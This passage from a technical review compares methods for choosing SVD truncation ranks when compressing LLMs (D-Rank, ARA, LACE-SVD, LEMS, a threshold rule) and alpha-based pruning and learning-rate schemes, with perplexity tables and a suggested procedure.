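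Mi and colleagues assume that truncating a matrix with effective rank R to rank k causes an error proportional to R/k. If each unit of rank costs ω parameters, minimising the total error within a fixed budget means setting the derivative of R/k + λωk to zero, where λ is the same for every matrix. This gives

k ∝ √(R/ω)

In LLaMA-7B, the effective rank of the value matrices was 118 in the first pair of blocks and 1,148 in the fourteenth. The second is 9.7 times the first, so the fourteenth pair gets √9.7 ≈ 3.1 times as much rank.

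The query and key matrices had effective ranks of only 6 to 33 in the pairs of blocks that the study lists. Jaiswal and colleagues also found these types to be the most concentrated. Because these ranks are low, Mi and colleagues move a further share of the rank, usually 30–40%, from query and key to value.

With 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters removed, perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, was 7.94 with SVD-LLM and 7.45 with D-Rank. Part of this gain comes from sharing factors between neighbouring blocks, which gave 7.74 without D-Rank's choice of ranks. The smallest query-to-value transfer in the reported tests is 20%, so they don't show how much the effective-rank formula contributes without the transfer.

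### Learned ranks and matrices left whole

*ARA* (Xv, Gao and colleagues, 2025) learns the ranks by gradient descent. Each matrix has a trainable cut-off in its list of singular values. Training adjusts all the cut-offs together to keep the model's loss low, with a penalty for missing the target size, and needs only 256 short text samples.

ARA can also leave a matrix in its original form. It compares the share of parameters that truncation keeps with a measure of retained output, which is 1 minus the square root of the discarded energy share. If truncation keeps 60% of a matrix's parameters and discards 25% of its energy, the retained output is 1 − √0.25 = 50%. This is less than 60%, so training pushes the matrix towards keeping its original form.

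With 20% of LLaMA-2 7B's parameters removed, ARA lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 from 8.38 with uniform ranks to 6.42, compared with 5.47 for the original model. Without the option of leaving matrices whole, ARA reached only 7.83, so about three-quarters of the improvement in loss came from that option. This supports the part of the threshold rule that spares some matrices almost entirely instead of trimming them all.

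ARA's choice of which matrices to cut partly matches Jaiswal and colleagues' labels. In LLaMA-2 7B, it cut the query and key matrices heavily and often left the value and down matrices whole. But it also tended to spare the gate matrix, which they count among the low-rank types. In Qwen3-8B, the key matrix mattered more than it did in LLaMA-2, so a list of low-rank types from one model family may not suit another.

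### Ranks from measured loss

*LACE-SVD* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measures the damage from compression directly. It compresses one block at a time to several candidate sizes, records how much the model's loss rises on sample text, and restores the block. An optimisation step then picks one size per block to minimise the sum of the recorded rises within the budget.

With 60% of LLaMA-7B's parameters removed, this allocation lowered WikiText-2 perplexity from 53.74 to 45.18. Adjusting the factors afterwards to correct accumulated errors lowered it further to 32.57. The allocation accounted for about a third of the total reduction in loss, and the final perplexity was still far above the original model's 5.68.

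Measuring the loss avoids any assumption about what a spectrum means. But the method tests each block while the others are intact, so it can miss damage that appears only when several compressed blocks interact.

### Why spectral energy can mislead

Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, make the most detailed case against setting ranks from spectra alone. They argue that losing 10% of the energy may do much more harm in one type of matrix than in another, and that errors from early blocks can grow as they pass through later ones. Their method, LEMS, estimates the cost of compressing a matrix as a product of three factors:

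cost = S(c) · a · (1 + b)

c is the share of parameters kept, and S(c) is the share of energy discarded. To find the scale factor a, LEMS truncates each matrix once to a tenth of its parameters, measures how much the model's predictions change, and divides that change by the energy discarded. The depth correction b is largest in the first block and shrinks towards the last.

Suppose that in this measurement, discarding 50% of matrix A's energy changes the predictions by 0.05, and discarding 25% of matrix B's changes them by 0.5. Dividing each change by the fraction discarded gives scale factors of 0.1 for A and 2 for B. If a milder cut would discard 20% of A's energy or 10% of B's, the estimated changes are 0.02 for A and 0.2 for B. Cutting A would therefore change the predictions a tenth as much as cutting B, even though it discards twice the share of energy.

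The table shows the effect of adding each factor, with 40% of the parameters removed. The values are perplexities on WikiText-2.

| Basis for the ranks | Llama 3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33.97 | 18.00 |
| Energy alone | 65.70 | 32.57 |
| Energy with measured scale | 27.56 | 15.58 |
| Energy with measured scale and depth correction | 16.08 | 15.07 |

Minimising the total energy loss worked much worse than using no spectral information. The same happened for Mistral-7B with 20% of its parameters removed, where uniform ranks gave 7.08, minimising energy loss alone gave 9.45 and full LEMS gave 5.92.

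The depth correction mattered greatly for Llama 3 but little for Qwen3. Thoma and colleagues found a matching difference in smaller models of the two families. Compressing blocks together did more damage than the sum of the damage from compressing each one alone, and the excess was much larger in Llama 3.2-3B than in Qwen3-4B.

However, energy helped when the search relied on it less heavily. When they used it to give every matrix a similar relative error, instead of minimising the total, perplexity with 20% removed was lower than with uniform ranks in all three models, falling from 7.08 to 6.48 in Mistral-7B, from 10.61 to 8.91 in Llama 3-8B, and from 12.25 to 12.11 in Qwen3-8B. The threshold rule applies one relative cut-off to every matrix, so it is closer to this equal-error search than to the one that failed.

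### No direct test of the threshold rule

All four methods have results for LLaMA-2 7B with 20% of the parameters removed. The original model's perplexity on WikiText-2 is 5.47.

| Method | Basis for the ranks | Uniform ranks | Method's ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Rank | Effective rank | 8.50 | 7.51 |
| LACE-SVD | Measured loss, with later error correction | 8.50 | 7.54 |
| ARA | Learned cut-offs | 8.38 | 6.42 |
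| LEMS | Energy, measured scale and depth | 7.31 | 6.05 |

The uniform baseline is lower for LEMS because Thoma and colleagues use a better decomposition, which also weights each matrix by how sensitive the loss is to its outputs. D-Rank and LACE-SVD change more than the ranks, so the table shows only roughly how much each allocation helps.

None of these studies tests the threshold rule of Jaiswal and colleagues, who compared it with uniform ranks, an outlier-based allocation, ASVD and SVD-LLM. Their results don't fit into the table because they measured perplexity on C4 and counted reductions in rank instead of parameters. Comparisons between papers are unreliable even on C4. The threshold ranks with ASVD reached a perplexity of 7.87 with about 86% of the model's parameters, and ARA reached 10.10 with about 81%, but the choice of calibration text could account for much of that gap.

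The choice of calibration text has a large effect on perplexity. When Mi and colleagues calibrated D-Rank on C4 instead of WikiText-2, LLaMA-7B's perplexity improved from 13.73 to 11.07 on C4 and worsened from 7.45 to 9.99 on WikiText-2. The plain threshold rule uses no calibration text, which is an advantage when the compressed model's future inputs are unknown.

A fair test would use the same decomposition, calibration text and number of parameters for every allocation. It would also include a version that cuts the query and key matrices by a fixed amount and leaves the other types unchanged, to show whether the individual spectra provide useful information beyond the matrix type.

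### Decisions based on alpha

Researchers also use alpha, the exponent of a power-law tail, to decide how strongly to prune a layer or how fast to train it. Lu and colleagues remove more weights from blocks with a high alpha because they consider these blocks under-trained, with less worth keeping. In LLaMA-7B, using FARMS to correct alpha for matrix shape clearly improved this method only at the highest pruning level.

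For setting truncation ranks, alpha was of little use. Xv and colleagues tested the FARMS version against uniform ranks, again measuring perplexity on WikiText-2:

| Model | Parameters removed | Uniform | Alpha with FARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 20% | 8.38 | 8.38 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 40% | 16.14 | 15.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20% | 13.99 | 14.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 29.45 | 34.50 |

The method reduces all seven matrices in a block by the same amount, so it can't reduce the query and key matrices while leaving the value matrix intact. This test therefore doesn't rule out using alpha to set each matrix's rank separately.

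TempBalance uses alpha during training to set a separate learning rate for each layer. *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training* (2023) introduces the method and reports better test results than ordinary stochastic gradient descent on four image datasets. *Model Balancing Helps Low-data Training and Fine-tuning* (2024) adapts it to transformers. Layers with an above-average alpha get a learning rate higher than the base rate, and layers with a below-average alpha get a lower one. The adjustment grows with the distance from the average. If three layers have alphas of 2.5, 3 and 5, the average is 3.5, so the layer at 3 would get a rate slightly below the base rate, the layer at 2.5 a somewhat lower one, and the layer at 5 a much higher one.

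Matrix shape can bias this rule too. Hu and colleagues found that VGG-19 trained with TempBalance was one percentage point more accurate when TempBalance left out the awkwardly shaped layers. Shuffling the same learning rates among the layers would test whether alpha itself contributes anything.

### Opposite treatment of the same block

A block with a flat spectrum usually fails the threshold test, so Jaiswal and colleagues would preserve it. If its alpha is also high, Lu and colleagues would prune it more than other blocks. The middle blocks of LLaMA-2 7B have the flattest sorted spectra, so this conflict is most likely to arise there.

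The two decisions can both be right because pruning and truncation remove different things. Pruning can greatly shrink an identity matrix, which is almost all zeros, but truncation would ruin it because it has full rank. The reverse is true of a matrix filled with ones, which has rank one and no zeros to prune. Jaiswal and colleagues therefore truncate the LRCs and prune the N-LRCs. In their 50% compressed model, moderate pruning of the N-LRCs raised perplexity by less than two points from the compressed model's starting level.

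The two methods conflict more directly in fine-tuning, where both set how much the same weights change. Query and key matrices tend to have steep sorted spectra and low alphas, so TempBalance would give them lower learning rates than the other matrices, while Jaiswal and colleagues would train them and freeze most of the rest. No experiment has compared the two choices on the same uncompressed model.

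Methods that only truncate also differ in which blocks they cut most. In LLaMA-2 7B, ARA gave lower ranks to the first three blocks and the last two, in line with the threshold rule. LACE-SVD cut the middle blocks more than the ends in the older LLaMA-7B, as did ARA in Qwen3-8B. An end block can have a concentrated spectrum and still be a bad place to cut if the model is very sensitive to small errors there. LACE-SVD also gives a whole block one size, so a single sensitive matrix can protect the other six from cuts. The evidence doesn't support a general rule to spare or cut the middle blocks.

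### A procedure for setting ranks and choosing what to train

1. Set the budget in parameters, and work out the rank below which factorising each matrix saves space. Leave a matrix whole if its planned rank is above that limit.
2. Use the threshold counts as a first set of ranks. If sample text from the intended use is available, choose the directions with an activation-weighted decomposition.
3. Truncate each matrix strongly on its own, measure the change in the model's predictions, and use it to rescale that matrix's energy curve. For 8-billion-parameter models, LEMS took 20 to 25 minutes for its whole search on one H200 GPU, and later searches with other budgets took about three minutes.
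4. Choose the ranks with the lowest total cost, truncate all the matrices together, and compare the result with uniform ranks at the same number of parameters. If the new ranks don't win on held-out text, use the uniform ones.
5. To repair a compressed model, train the truncated factors first, and compare them with LoRA at the same training cost.
6. To teach an uncompressed model a new task, start with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Train only the LRCs if they also beat a random set of matrices of the same size on that task.
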